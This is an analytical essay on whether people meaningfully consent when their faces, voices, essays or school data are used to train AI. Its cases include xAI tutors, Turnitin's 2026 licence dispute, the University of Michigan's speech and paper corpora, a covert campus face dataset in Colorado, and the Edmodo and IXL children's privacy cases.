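Performers can also suspend their consent to the generation of new material during a strike, TRT World reports. Without that right, a studio could keep using a striking actor's replica. SAG-AFTRA explained in a bulletin about earlier terms that any consent a member gave before a strike would count as suspended until the strike ended. By contrast, xAI asked its tutors for a perpetual licence and couldn't tell them how to withdraw.

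The union also negotiated time for performers to think. Under a deal for commercials that its board approved in April 2025, the same month as Skippy, producers generally have to give them 48 hours' notice before work that involves creating or using a replica (DLA Piper, 2025). Tutors at xAI received the form before the lawyer had explained what it was for.

Under these agreements, the union sets minimum terms and each performer decides whether to have a replica made. Performers may still be under pressure to agree, because a studio may prefer to hire people who sign. Rules about replicas might also have done little for the Skippy tutors if xAI used their recordings only to train Ani on how people move and talk in general.

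### How one worker's sale weakens the others

Cullen and her colleagues give an economic reason for workers to bargain together. They model a firm that trains an AI system on records of its employees' work and can then get by more easily without them. The records are partly interchangeable, so once the firm has one worker's records, the next worker's add less.

Suppose a company could build an avatar worth $8,000 with recordings from either of two tutors, or one worth $10,000 with recordings from both. If each tutor bargains alone while the company expects a deal with the other, her recordings add only $2,000. An equal split with the company gives her $1,000, so the two tutors get $2,000 in total. If they bargain as a pair, the company gets no recordings without a deal, so an equal split of the full $10,000 gives them $5,000 between them. When two workers' data are perfect substitutes, each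 worker's data add nothing to what the other has supplied, and if they bargain separately, they get none of the gains.

The sale can also hurt a colleague who refuses to sell. Once the system can do part of her job, the firm needs her less and can offer her lower wages. Refusing keeps her own data out of the system but doesn't protect her from a system trained on her colleagues' data. Even when each seller consents freely, consent can't solve this problem, because the person who agrees isn't the only one harmed.

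The argument fits call centre workers or voice actors better than it fits the tutors who trained Skippy, since a talking avatar doesn't obviously replace tutors. But xAI didn't need any particular tutor's face, so a tutor on her own had little bargaining power, and xAI could have let her refuse with almost no harm to the project.

Workers mostly prefer to sell their data individually. In the economists' survey of American workers, 70 percent of those who had learned how work data trains AI supported a right to sell their own. *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a later version of the study that tested what people do with such a right. The researchers showed half of 971 participants on a paid survey site a video explaining that records of people's work, including their survey answers, can train AI. The other half saw a similar video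 without that information. The researchers then offered everyone $10 for permission to use their past survey answers. Forty-one percent of those who had seen the explanation refused, compared with 25 percent of the others. The results show that people hold back more when they know what the data is for, but the percentages don't transfer to xAI because survey answers are much less personal than a face.

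### What a union can't solve

A majority that can sell everyone's data can overrule a worker who objects. If the tutors had owned their recordings collectively and voted to license them for Ani, the licence would have included the recordings of colleagues who found the character degrading. A majority could also stop a worker who badly wanted the money from selling. Cullen and colleagues don't model conflicts within the union, so their model can't show how serious these problems would be.

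SAG-AFTRA avoids much of this by letting each performer make the final decision. This protects performers who object, but it weakens the group's bargaining power because studios can still make separate deals with willing members. Minimum terms limit how far those members can undercut the others. For faces and voices, this is probably the better compromise, since a colleague's vote is a poor reason to let a company imitate someone.

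Most American workers have no union, and xAI's tutors would be hard to organise because they work remotely on temporary contracts. In a recent advertisement, *AI Tutor, Video*, SpaceXSI warns applicants that the job's length may change "with minimal notice". *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) proposes trusted, guild-like organisations that would bargain over data on behalf of the people who produce it. Such an organisation could negotiate for people who share no workplace, but only if it represented enough of them. If 200 tutors joined and refused to record their faces, xAI could ask the other 700 or hire other people.

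## Student essays submitted to Turnitin

Turnitin is an online service that schools and universities pay for to check whether students have copied their essays. In 2007 four American high school students sued the company that ran it, iParadigms, for keeping their papers without permission. According to Judge Traxler (2009) in *A.V. v. iParadigms, LLC*, a student clicked "I Agree" to the website's terms and uploaded a paper, and the software compared it with web pages, journals and other students' papers. If the school had chosen the archiving option, Turnitin also kept the paper to compare with later students' work.

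According to the students' complaint, both schools in the case gave a zero for any assignment not submitted through Turnitin. Both had also chosen to have Turnitin archive the papers it received. Three of the students wrote on their papers that they objected to archiving, but Turnitin archived the papers anyway. The company said that nobody there read submissions.

### How the courts avoided the question of consent

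A district court ruled for the company in 2008. It held that the students had made a binding agreement by clicking, and that copyright law allowed the archiving in any case. The law firm Proskauer summarises how the court dealt with the students' three arguments against the agreement:

- They had objected in writing. The court replied that users had to accept the terms "without modification", so a note on a paper could not change them.
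- They were minors, who can usually cancel a contract under Virginia law. The court held that they couldn't cancel this one after taking its benefits, which were a grade and the legal standing to bring the lawsuit.
- They had agreed under duress. The court found that iParadigms had put no pressure on them, and that they could not use the schools' pressure against the company. It added that this pressure wasn't wrongful anyway, because schools "have a right to decide how to monitor and address plagiarism".

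The reasoning about benefits is hard to accept. The students needed Turnitin to get a grade only because their schools required it, and it is strange to count the chance to sue over a contract as one of its benefits. In *Clickthrough Agreement Binding Against Minors*, the law professor Eric Goldman called student consent "illusory", partly because many students would fail if they didn't submit. He agreed that the duress came from the schools, but thought another court might have used it to find the contract unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce.

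The appeals court also ruled for the company on copyright, but it relied only on fair use, an American rule that lets people make reasonable use of a work without the owner's consent. Traxler considered the four factors that Congress lists:

1. The purpose of the use: Turnitin made money from the papers, but it used them to catch copying, which was nothing like the students' purpose in writing them.
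2. The nature of the work: some papers were unpublished fiction and poetry, which copyright protects strongly, but Turnitin's comparison had nothing to do with their creative content.
3. The amount used: Turnitin copied whole papers, but only to compare them.
4. The effect on the market: the archive might make it harder to sell old essays to cheats, but the students testified that they would never do that, and Turnitin wasn't selling a substitute.

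The court decided that the company did not need the students' permission to archive their papers, so it declined to consider whether they had given it.

This reasoning supports some kinds of AI training better than others. A program that estimates whether a person or a machine wrote an essay has to learn from how students write, so it depends on their expression more than the old archive did. But it doesn't write essays, whereas a writing assistant trained on student papers could produce the same kind of text. The court didn't consider either kind of program, and its decision does not bind courts in Britain, where the next big dispute began.

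### The licence Turnitin proposed in 2026

Turnitin serves more than 71 million students, and 98 percent of British universities use it, according to *Turnitin user agreement changes postponed after Higher Education sector backlash* (Carrillo, 2026). The company planned to introduce a new user agreement on 14 July 2026. The University Times' *British and Irish Students Express Concern Over Turnitin AI Policy* (2026) quotes the disputed clause, under which Turnitin could use submissions for "improving or developing AI tools and other products, features, or services" after combining them or removing identifying details.

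The day before the launch, organisations representing British universities intervened, and Turnitin paused the change for 60 days. By 23 July it had ruled out any change during the 2026–27 academic year, according to *Turnitin End User License Agreement (EULA) and AI changes* (Piatt, 2026), which was addressed to staff at the University of Sussex. *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount* (Luckhurst, 2026) reports that several universities had taken their concerns to UCISA, a membership body that supports universities' use of technology.

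Turnitin has said that it will redraft the terms with UCISA and won't introduce them before September 2027. *Turnitin proposal to train AI on student work draws criticism* (Reilly, 2026) reports that the company told Queen's University in Canada it would give at least 30 days' notice of any future change. Thirty days would be very little time for a university to move all its assignments to another system.

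In August, without waiting for the new draft, the University of Southampton announced that it would not renew its contract beyond 2026–27 and told staff not to use Turnitin on courses starting from 14 September. According to its notice to staff, *Turnitin* (2026), any institution that wanted to keep the service would have had to accept the new terms.

In Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI* (2026), Turnitin denied using customer or student work to train Clarity, its writing tool with an AI assistant. But a spokesperson said anonymised student submissions might help improve the company's detection and assessment tools. Turnitin later told Luckhurst that it trains a classifier, which sorts text into likely human or likely AI writing, but not a generative model.

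Southampton objected to what the new terms would permit, while Turnitin described what it was doing at the time. Sam Dickinson (2026), an officer of the students' union at York, made a similar point in *A supplier shouldn't be able to rewrite who owns students' essays*. Turnitin had said it had "no plans" to use student essays for generative AI, but it could change its plans without breaking a contract, and the proposed clause covered AI tools of every kind. Dickinson added that anonymising an essay doesn't address copyright, because putting the essay in a training set still involves copying it.

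The pause also left the existing terms in place. Outside the European Union, students who submit papers have for years granted Turnitin a "perpetual, worldwide, irrevocable license" to use them for providing its services and improving the quality of those services. The 2026 clause would have extended the license to developing new products.

### The school's penalty and the company's licence

When a university requires a student to use Turnitin, the pressure comes from the university, but the company receives the licence. The district court thought this protected the company. On Millum's account of third-party threats, it doesn't, because an illegitimate threat that is strong enough to control a decision can invalidate consent no matter who makes it.

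The threat of a zero is enough to make most students submit their essays, so whether their consent is valid depends on whether the school may legitimately impose that penalty. The district court's remark about the schools' rights therefore matters more than its point about who applied the pressure. But that remark covers only the right to deal with plagiarism, and the court did not have to decide whether a school may also make its students help to develop a product.

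The case also differs from that of the call centre manager who threatens workers to make them sign a release. A university threatens to fail students who don't hand in their work, but it may not care whether Turnitin gets a licence. Turnitin itself requires the licence, at a point when students can no longer back out.

Suppose a state requires every car to have an annual safety inspection, and the only approved garage won't inspect a car until the owner licenses her dashcam footage to it. The state's right to require the inspection doesn't entitle the garage to the footage. The owner can complain about the garage, and also about the state if it knew of the condition when it approved the garage.

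Turnitin can't claim innocence either. Traxler noted that schools that subscribe typically require their students to submit through it. At York, university policy only encourages using Turnitin, but the health sciences department has required it for assessed work since 2023–24. A company that knows this should look for an arrangement that an unwilling student would prefer. Turnitin could do the obvious thing and check her essay without using it for product development, just as it already let schools turn off archiving.

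### Does the power to require an essay include the licence?

Universities require many things that students would rather avoid, such as sitting supervised exams and letting external examiners read their work. Plagiarism checks are a reasonable addition, because cheating is unfair to honest students. A shared archive makes these checks much better. Thomas Lancaster of Imperial College London told Times Higher Education that a university using only its own tool can't easily detect an essay copied from a friend at another university. Each student's archived paper helps protect the value of other students' grades.

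Someone defending the 2026 clause could extend this argument to training. Matching text against old papers won't catch an essay a chatbot wrote from scratch, so the software has to learn to recognise AI writing, and genuine student essays could help with that. The University of Westminster warns that AI detectors risk falsely accusing students, particularly those who aren't native English speakers. If training on more of their essays would reduce those errors, a ban on training could hurt the students it was meant to protect.

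The argument against is that a university has power over an essay because it has to examine the student who wrote it. According to Dickinson, York's regulations limit the licence that each student grants to "the purposes of examination of that Student", which includes sharing the work with anti-plagiarism companies. Using the essay to develop a new product after the student has graduated has nothing to do with examining her. Osborne Sandford (2026) reported in *Turnitin considers using students’ submitted work to train AI tools* that Turnitin's change would contradict Bristol's guidelines on using student work for commercial gain.

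A university could not fail a student for refusing to write an advertisement for one of its suppliers. Asking her to license an essay she has already written burdens her less, but it still uses her need for a grade to get something that marking doesn't require.

The case for requiring the licence is strongest for the detector that a student's own university uses. A university could reasonably make students contribute their essays if there were good evidence that the detector worked and that the essays improved it. That evidence may be hard to find. Westminster calls the detectors' results "probabilistic rather than conclusive" and thinks better assignments are a more effective long-term response to AI than detection.

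Even strong evidence about the detector would not justify using essays for "other products, features, or services", which could include a writing assistant that Turnitin sells to students at other institutions. As with the prison phone calls, the authority to collect material for one purpose doesn't justify every profitable use of that material.

Storing essays that students had to submit also creates a risk unrelated to training. In *Letter from Turnitin CEO Chris Caren to customers on 23 November 2026*, Caren (2026) disclosed unauthorised activity in some of the company's customer-facing systems. Turnitin was still investigating its extent, and Caren did not say whether anyone had accessed student papers. If someone had, the universities that made students upload their work would be partly responsible.

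### What a university can refuse

Three students objected in writing, but Turnitin archived their papers anyway. Two decades later, when universities objected, the company stopped the change within a day because it could not ignore the institutions that paid it.

Universities could also leave Turnitin without too much expense or disruption. Southampton moved assignments to Blackboard, a course website with its own plagiarism checker, SafeAssign. Westminster was already handling about a third of its submissions through Blackboard when it decided to drop Turnitin. Dickinson reports that Southampton avoided the expense of buying out its contract by telling departments to stop using the service.

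This is a good argument for giving institutions some control over their members' data, but a power to refuse on students' behalf doesn't include a power to agree for them. If a university refuses the licence, its students keep the rights they had, whereas if it accepts, it helps the company obtain rights that often belong to them. At Queen's, for example, students retain copyright in the work they submit through Turnitin.

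A university's refusal also does little about essays that Turnitin already has, because leaving does not revoke the permanent licence that students granted. Southampton let courses already running keep using the service, so some of its students were still granting the licence after the university had decided to leave.

Universities have often accepted Turnitin's terms. The Markup's *California colleges spend millions to catch plagiarism and AI* (2025) reports that Californian colleges renewed their subscriptions year after year, although students had to let Turnitin keep their papers forever. In 2020 more than 1,000 staff and students asked the City University of New York not to renew. Its board renewed for five years at a cost of nearly $2 million, with no votes against and the student representative abstaining, Vice reported.

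### The universities' own reasons

Southampton said it was protecting its own data and intellectual property as well as its students'. Newcastle was worried about both staff and student data when it decided to leave. University College London said it decided to phase out Turnitin's submission and marking tool because of the proposed licence, according to Times Higher Education's *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns* (2026).

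Two North American institutions had acted before the British dispute. Capilano University (2026), in Canada, ended access in April and criticised a database "built entirely on student labour". Arcadia University's *Turnitin AI Writing Detection* (2026) explains that the university, on its lawyers' advice, didn't renew its AI detection contract because the terms had changed.

Caren admitted that Turnitin had communicated the change badly, but said that some universities short of money were using it as an excuse not to renew (Times Higher Education's *Turnitin chief* (2026)). A chief executive who is losing customers has an obvious motive to say this. The claim doesn't apply to Westminster, which never mentioned student data. Its reasons included the confusion of running two submission systems and the declining value of plagiarism checks.

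Students benefit when their university refuses, whatever its motive. But a university that leaves because Turnitin costs too much might have accepted the same licence at a lower price. The Markup found that Turnitin charged Californian colleges very different amounts for the same product, so the company has room to bargain. If it offered a discount in return for training rights, it would in effect be paying the university for its students' essays. Lancaster thinks that neither universities nor students recognise how valuable the essays are, and suggests that a group of universities might build its own detector and keep control of the data.

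Students had little visible part in stopping the change in July. Their unions were campaigning against it by the autumn, when it was already on hold. The president of NUS Scotland, which represents Scottish students, said students had not signed up or consented to a compulsory platform using their work to train AI. In *Turnitin's licence pause gives SUs a year to ask questions*, a guide for students' unions, Sivarajah and Jim Dickinson (2026) urged unions to use the delay to press for a review of the service's cost, the evidence for it and the ownership of students' work. The unions have good reason to hurry, because Turnitin is redrafting the terms with a body whose members are universities, not students.

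### Keeping the service but limiting the training

A university that needs Turnitin can also try to limit what the company does with submissions. In the University of Ottawa's *5A*, the contract terms on data use, Turnitin gets broad permission to improve its products and develop new ones, including AI products, provided that nobody is identifiable. The terms then restrict that permission:

- Turnitin may train its AI detector on submissions only if the university has enabled the detector and does not keep its papers in a private repository.
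- Turnitin may not give submissions to outside AI companies to train their models.
- The permission relates to "purely statistical data", such as word counts, the language of a submission and how people use the service.

The last restriction is hard to reconcile with the permission to develop AI products, since word counts alone wouldn't teach a model much about writing. A student could read the whole clause and still not know whether her essay might help train a writing assistant. The ban on supplying outside companies is much clearer, and would prevent Turnitin from passing the university's essays to another developer for use in its chatbot.

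If the private repository lets a university have essays checked without letting them train the detector, then training isn't a necessary part of the service. That makes it harder to defend a licence that every student must accept. But the university controls both settings at Ottawa. If it enables the detector and keeps papers in the shared archive, the terms give an objecting student no way to keep her essay out of the detector's training.

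In 2025, California State University paid OpenAI $17 million for 18 months of ChatGPT Edu, a version of the chatbot for universities. Reporters who tested it found that sharing data for training was off by default, although users could turn it on (Piedmont Exedra's *Cal State struck a deal with OpenAI* (2026)). Turnitin's customers also pay for their service, so they could reasonably ask for the same default.

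Students got this protection without having much say over the contract. Katie Karroum, an officer of the association that represents Cal State's more than 470,000 students, said that the university neither consulted the association nor warned it. The university replied that it had based its search for a supplier on recommendations from a committee that included students and faculty. The university also had its own interest in the contract, since campuses and individuals had been buying separate accounts and OpenAI was the cheapest option.

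Students who had no part in that negotiation could still decide what happened to their own chats. Turnitin could add a similar setting to its upload page, off by default, and hide each student's answer from whoever marks the essay.

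## University recordings and photographs of students reused for AI

In February 2024 Susan Zhang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, received a sponsored LinkedIn message offering recordings and student papers from the University of Michigan for training language models. Gizmodo's *University of Michigan Says It's Not Selling Student Data to AI Companies* reported prices of $15,595 for 85 hours of speech, $12,595 for 829 papers, or $25,000 for both. The Daily Beast's *Is the University of Michigan Is Selling Student Data to Train AI?* reported that the free sample from the seller, Catalyst Research Alliance, included a biotechnology lecture from February 1999.

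Zhang posted the message online, and the university quickly disowned it. Colleen Mastony, a university spokesperson, said that a new vendor had sent out inaccurate information, that the university had told it to stop, and that the vendor had not sold or shared anything. She added that student volunteers had contributed the material "under signed consent" to two studies, one between 1997 and 2000 and the other between 2006 and 2007. Catalyst eventually removed the offer from its website, according to 404 Media's *University of Michigan Sells Recordings of Study Groups and Office Hours*.

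Michigan's contributors were apparently volunteers, unlike Turnitin's users, who had to hand over their essays to pass a course. The volunteers may therefore have consented freely, but they consented to a different use, long before anyone was selling text to chatbot developers.

### What the volunteers agreed to

The recordings are part of the Michigan Corpus of Academic Spoken English. *MICASE Manual* (Simpson, Lee and Leicher, 2003) describes 152 events from university life, including lectures, study groups, eight office hours, five advising sessions and four dissertation defences. The university's English Language Institute wanted to learn how people talk on campus and to develop better materials for teaching and testing English learners. In The University Record's *Project probes the mysteries of academic language*, the linguist John Swales gave the example of the word "just", which speakers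 use to soften what they say in ways that linguists didn't understand well.

The same institute compiled the papers, all of which had received A grades. VARIENG's *Michigan Corpus of Upper-Level Student Papers (MICUSP)* dates the compilation to 2004–2009, a longer period than the university gave in its statement.

"Signed consent" was also a slight exaggeration. According to the manual, the main speakers on the recordings consented in writing and the other participants only verbally. Simpson and her colleagues did not include the consent form in the manual's appendices, and Mastony did not quote it. Her statement therefore did not make clear whether the volunteers had agreed to linguistic research, to any research, or to any use the university later chose.

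Anyone may use the transcripts for study, teaching and research, but commercial uses such as textbooks and tests need the university's permission and may require a fee. These terms apply to users of the collection and don't show what the speakers accepted. But according to the manual, the institute couldn't release some of the sound files because speakers had restricted their consent. Römer (2010), in *Michigan Corpus of Academic Spoken English (MICASE)*, notes that the online version hides or deletes some speakers' words for the same reason, so the university was evidently still respecting those limits years later.

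### Were the students free to refuse?

Mastony's reply conflated whether the volunteers could have refused with whether their consent covered commercial training. A student might willingly sign a form that allows only linguistic research, or sign one that allows any use because she would fail if she refused.

A student whose professor invites her to join a study may agree for the sake of her grade, even if the professor would never punish a refusal. American ethics boards therefore often want someone else to ask, so that students don't have to refuse the person who grades them. For example, a colleague might visit the class and collect the consent forms while the professor waits outside.

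The colleague usually keeps the names of those who took part from the professor until the grades are final. Otherwise, the professor might resent students who refused, or put them at a disadvantage by favouring the volunteers out of gratitude. Students need to know about the delay before they decide, or it can't reassure them.

If a course gives credit for taking part in research, OHRP asks for an equal alternative, which means students who refuse don't lose marks. If the alternative to half an hour of questionnaires were a ten-page essay, nearly everyone would pick the questionnaires, and nobody could tell who had wanted to be in the study.

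These safeguards work less well for doctoral students, who may depend on a supervisor's references long after the last grade.

The Michigan papers meet this standard fairly well. A teacher must have graded each one before it could qualify as an A paper, so refusing to contribute it could not have lowered that grade. Refusing is harder during office hours, because a student who has come for help with her coursework can't easily hide from her professor whether she agrees to the recording. For small meetings, the research assistants set up the equipment and left so as not to intrude, but this meant that a student who changed her mind halfway through was alone with the professor. A doctoral candidate at a dissertation defence has even more reason to agree. None of the 2024 press reports describes a student who felt pressured, but the reporters were mostly asking about the sale.

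### How far an old consent extends

Even if every volunteer was free to refuse, the university would still need to show that their consent covered commercial training. Michigan's case would be strongest if the forms asked for broad consent, meaning agreement to a wide range of future research without details of each project.

There is a good case for broad consent, because researchers can rarely predict what a collection will be useful for. Linguists have since used the Michigan papers to study topics such as how students express doubt. Asking hundreds of people again before every project would take more effort than many of the projects justify. Some volunteers would also rather agree once than answer repeated requests over 25 years. People who give broad consent aren't necessarily misinformed, because they can know that they are leaving the details to others.

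Some later uses are also so close to the original that asking again would be pointless. Swales and Römer report in *CABank English MICASE Corpus* that in 2017 the institute let TalkBank, an archive of recorded speech, include the collection. A volunteer who was content for linguists to study her speech on Michigan's website has little reason to object if they study it on another site.

But broad consent is informative only if people have some idea of what kind of use they are accepting. Someone who donated an hour of speech to linguists was giving it to research and to people learning English. Selling the recording to any AI company that can pay changes who benefits, and the speaker can't easily take it back once a company has trained on it. Lindsay Weinberg, who studies student surveillance at Purdue University, wrote in Inside Higher Ed that it was unclear whether the students had agreed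 to such a sale or even imagined it.

The consent that volunteers gave in 1999 might cover some AI uses, even though nobody was thinking about chatbots then. A reasonable test is whether a fair number of volunteers would have hesitated if the form had mentioned the new use. If a company used the recordings to build a tutor that helps foreign students follow lectures, that would be close to what the institute wanted to do itself, and the institute had already foreseen commercial textbooks and tests. A volunteer would have much better grounds for complaint if the company built a telephone sales agent. Catalyst was offering the data for training language models in general, so a buyer could apparently have built either product. Unless the form said much more than the university has claimed, the sale would probably have failed the test.

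A sale would also have made individual restrictions harder to respect. Some transcripts carry a note that limits quotation of particular passages. A linguist can follow the note, but a model that had memorised the passage might reproduce it without the note.

Michigan could have asked its volunteers for consent again. American student privacy law might not have required this, because Weinberg explains that universities have wide discretion to share student records with contractors. But universities are quite good at finding graduates to ask for donations, so Michigan could have written to the volunteers it could trace and left everyone else out of the sale.

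Researchers who make new collections can avoid much of this trouble. *Database InformedConsentForm*, a British form for speech recordings, lets people join the study but keep their recordings out of a database, or limit which types of users get access. The researchers promise to destroy the recordings after ten years. At Eastern Michigan University, researchers who collect identifiable data must tell participants whether anyone may later remove the identifiers and reuse the data without asking again.

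The dialect archive IDEA lists AI in its waiver as one of the media through which it may publish and distribute recordings. Michigan's volunteers probably had less warning than this. But a contributor could easily think the waiver only describes where people will hear her recording, and not realise that a company might use it to train a model on her accent.

Developers can still get the Michigan collections even though Catalyst was stopped. Both are free for research and teaching through the University of Michigan's *The Michigan Corpora*, and WAC Clearinghouse's *About the Corpus* links to a script that downloads the papers in bulk. The papers' licence allows only non-commercial academic use, but a company that ignored it would pay nothing, and the university might never find out. Zhang told Gizmodo that licensing was better than taking data without attribution, though she expected the reseller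 to keep all the profits.

### The camera in Colorado

In 2012 and 2013 Terrance Boult, a computer science professor at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, photographed students without anyone asking for their consent. He aimed a camera with a telephoto lens out of a window at a campus sidewalk 100 to 150 metres away. The camera took a picture every second on 20 days. The researchers scheduled it for the breaks between classes to catch as many faces as possible.

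The result was the UnConstrained College Students dataset. Harvey (2021), in *UnConstrained College Students Dataset*, counts 16,149 photographs of more than 1,700 identifiable people. Günther, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Unconstrained Face Detection and Open-Set Face Recognition Challenge*, count over 70,000 faces. The researchers marked the faces by hand and gave a number to each person they could match across pictures, so that others could test whether software recognised the same person in different pictures. They could not identify about half of the faces.

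Much of the funding came from American military and intelligence agencies, including the Office of Naval Research, Special Operations Command and IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies. The wider project cost $3.3 million and used ten datasets, according to *Furor over facial recognition technology lands on UCCS campus*, an article that George Mason University reposted. Boult said the project was meant to help soldiers recognise a bomber on a watch list from a safe distance, and that he never gave the photographs to the government.

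The university's ethics board exempted the collection from most of the research rules. The University of Colorado Colorado Springs' *Addressing concerns from the non research community* says this was because the team observed people in a public space, where they could not expect privacy, and did not interact with them. It also says the exemption dates from the team's first application for funding. The project began in 2007, so the board apparently made its decision about five years before the first photograph was taken.

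Boult told reporters that he had waited five years to release the pictures, by which time most of the students would have graduated. But outside teams were already using them for a competition in 2017, about four years after the last ones were taken. The dataset remained available until April 2019. Harvey had published the time stamps embedded in the files, which matter because the original researchers had said that a student with a regular class would appear at the same time almost every week.

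The team explained the withdrawal mainly on technical grounds, saying that the embedded details narrowed down the likely matches and so spoiled the competition. Boult also told the student newspaper that keeping location data in the files violated privacy (Schmidt, 2019, *UCCS research for facial recognition proved technology not ready*).

The dataset returned in 2024 without those details and with the number of faces increased to more than 85,000. For the new competition, Kasım, Boult and colleagues put 1,000 of the people on a watch list and asked entrants to pick them out of the crowd (*Watchlist Challenge*, 2024). Some entrants trained their systems on the photographs. The University of Colorado Colorado Springs' *UCCS Database License Agreement* allows companies to use the data to evaluate products but not to train them. Kasım and colleagues also describe the location as the university's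 "private premises". This doesn't strictly contradict the ethics board, since a private owner can open a path to everyone, but it's an odd phrase for a place the team had called public to explain the exemption.

### Could Boult have asked?

Boult kept the photography secret mainly because people change their expressions when they know someone is photographing them. This is a good reason, since a system tested only on cooperative faces may fail on a real street. He also argued in KUNC's *Study On Colorado Springs Campus Took Secret Pictures To Enhance Facial Recognition* (2019) that better software means fewer cases of mistaken identity. The research had a useful result too. In 2013, the best programs were only about 30 percent accurate at long distance, and Boult told the government that the technology wasn't ready.

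This explains why Boult couldn't ask beforehand, but he could still have asked afterwards. Psychologists who have to mislead their subjects normally explain the deception when the experiment is over. Boult could have put up notices at the end of each day's photography, while people still remembered what they had been wearing, and deleted the photographs of anyone who objected. Asking was evidently possible for part of the project, since a team at the University of Maryland got permission from its subjects and Boult got it from a minority of his.

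A student who walks to class through a public space accepts that other people will see her, and perhaps that she will appear in a tourist's photograph. That doesn't mean she accepts being photographed by a hidden camera throughout the semester so that strangers can test facial recognition on her. The students also had to get to class, and they couldn't avoid a camera they didn't know about. Boult himself said that European law would not have allowed the method.

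### A stretched consent or none at all

Suppose you lend your neighbour your car to drive to the hospital, and she rents it out for the weekend. Someone else's car is taken from the street that same weekend and returned undamaged. Neither owner agreed to this. Your neighbour has also abused your kindness, but at least you know who has your car and can ring her.

The Michigan volunteers knew that the recordings existed and which university to complain to, and some had set limits. The Colorado students had no such knowledge, and no chance to set limits, until the story reached the press. Never asking people is therefore usually worse for them. It was clearly worse here, because the photographs were used in a surveillance project that many students might have refused to help, while Michigan stopped its vendor before any sale.

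Stretching consent to cover a new use does more damage to consent itself. Michigan could point to signatures, and Weinberg thinks its statement helped calm public anger, although the statement didn't show that anyone had agreed to AI training. If agreeing to a linguistics project can later count as agreeing to the sale of the recordings, a cautious student should refuse to take part in future linguistics research.

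### Why removing names doesn't settle it

Both universities stressed that their data contained no names. As with the essays, this doesn't address a student's objection to what the data is for. A face or voice can also identify someone without a name. Catalyst's sample recording came with a course title and a date, so an old timetable might be enough to identify the lecturer. The Michigan manual lists the defence of a dissertation on artificial intelligence, and a library catalogue would considerably narrow down whose defence it was.

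The main privacy risk the Colorado researchers identified was that someone would recognise an acquaintance in a photograph and learn where to find her. They delayed the release for that reason, but the delay did not protect staff and long-term students who still used the same sidewalk.

The lack of names also makes it harder to leave the dataset. Boult offered to delete the pictures of anyone who asked, but his team didn't know who was in them. A student who wants to be removed can search through the pictures herself or send in a clear photograph of her face so that face recognition software can look for her, which the team admits is ironic. The software will miss the blurry pictures, so someone must check those by eye. The team can ask everyone who downloaded her pictures to delete them, but deleting them won't remove the pictures' influence from a system that has already trained on them.

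## Schools and parents who consent for children

Most university students are adults, so a university can at least ask them for consent, but a school that gives a ten-year-old an app has to get it from someone else.

Edmodo offered American schools virtual classrooms where teachers could share materials and hold discussions. It collected pupils' names, email addresses, dates of birth and phone numbers, and used their data for advertising. In May 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2023), which enforces the US children's privacy law, accused the company of doing this without parents' consent.

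Edmodo had left schools to deal with consent. Teachers who signed up for the free version were given a link to its terms and privacy policy but didn't have to read them. The terms falsely stated that teachers and their schools were "solely" responsible for complying with the law, and didn't adequately explain what Edmodo collected or how teachers were supposed to get parents' consent. Even a well-informed school could not have approved the advertising, because the FTC lets schools authorise data collection only for educational purposes.

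The settlement included a $6 million penalty, which the FTC suspended because Edmodo could not pay. The company had already stopped operating in the United States. If it ever returns, the order sets these conditions:

- It may not make a child hand over more data than an activity needs in order to take part.
- It may not use children's data for non-educational purposes such as advertising or building profiles.
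- It must meet several requirements before relying on a school's authorisation, and may not use schools as go-betweens to collect consent from parents.
- It must publish what it collects and why, and delete the data on a schedule.
- It must delete any models or algorithms developed with data that neither a parent nor a school had properly authorised.

The case was about advertising, but the last condition matters for AI training because it covers models as well as records. Having to delete a model would be a much more serious threat to a company whose main product was a single large model.

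### From the child to the company

Suppose a ten-year-old's teacher sets a weekly story on a writing app, and the app's terms let the company train models on the stories. The company's claim to have consent passes through four people or organisations:

1. The child is too young to give valid consent.
2. Her parent may consent for her. Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, known as COPPA, a company must notify parents and get their verifiable consent before it collects personal information online from a child under 13.
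3. The school authorises the collection on the parent's behalf. When the FTC wrote its first COPPA rule in 1999, it said that a company could presume the school had obtained the parent's consent.
4. The company relies on the school, which may in practice mean one teacher who clicked through a sign-up page.

A parent's consent can be missing even if nobody in this chain lies. The company assumes that the school asked her, while the school may think its own approval is enough. She might first hear of the app when her daughter needs help logging in.

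If a class requires an app that uses students' data to train AI, a child can't refuse without failing to do her homework. Her parents can refuse only if somebody tells them about the training, and if they do refuse, she may miss the lesson. The school can refuse without harming her education, because it can choose a different app for everyone. But it has less reason to object than the family does, particularly if it gets the app free in return for the data.

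A school that refuses can also lose access to a product it needs. In November 2026, teachers, parents and students in Chicago protested against a Google policy that denied schools Google Search unless they also enabled AI features such as Gemini, according to Education Week's *Google Faces Lawsuit From Parents Over AI in Schools* (2026). Parents from eight states then sued to have Gemini removed from Google's classroom products. Mion's *Parents file lawsuit seeking to block Google's AI tools in school systems* (2026) reports their claim that the company essentially forces students to use its chatbot. A supplier could make an essential product conditional on a training licence in the same way.

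### Does staying in the class count as agreeing?

Three mothers of children in Kansas public schools alleged that IXL Learning, which makes classroom software, had collected and made money from their families' data without consent. IXL wanted an arbitrator to hear the case instead of a court, as its terms with the school districts provided. It argued that the districts had accepted those terms as the parents' agents.

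In *Shanahan v. IXL Learning, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit rejected the argument that schools had agreed to arbitration on parents' behalf. In IXL's terms, schools declared that they had authority to consent for parents, but under California law no one becomes another person's agent just by claiming to be. The declaration also covered only data collection, not arbitration. The FTC's *Brief for Amicus Curiae Federal Trade Commission in Support of Appellees* (2025) had supported the mothers who sued IXL, arguing that COPPA doesn't make schools the agents of parents. It also quoted the agency's earlier policy that responsibility for compliance is "on businesses, not schools or parents".

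The mothers did less well on IXL's second argument, that they had accepted its terms by letting their children keep using the software after learning what the terms were. The trial judge thought this acceptance might not be voluntary, because Kansas children have to go to school. The appeals judges replied that insurance contracts bind drivers even though the law makes them buy insurance. They added that Kansas requires children to attend school, not to use IXL. They sent the case back and put the burden on the mothers to prove that the continued use was involuntary.

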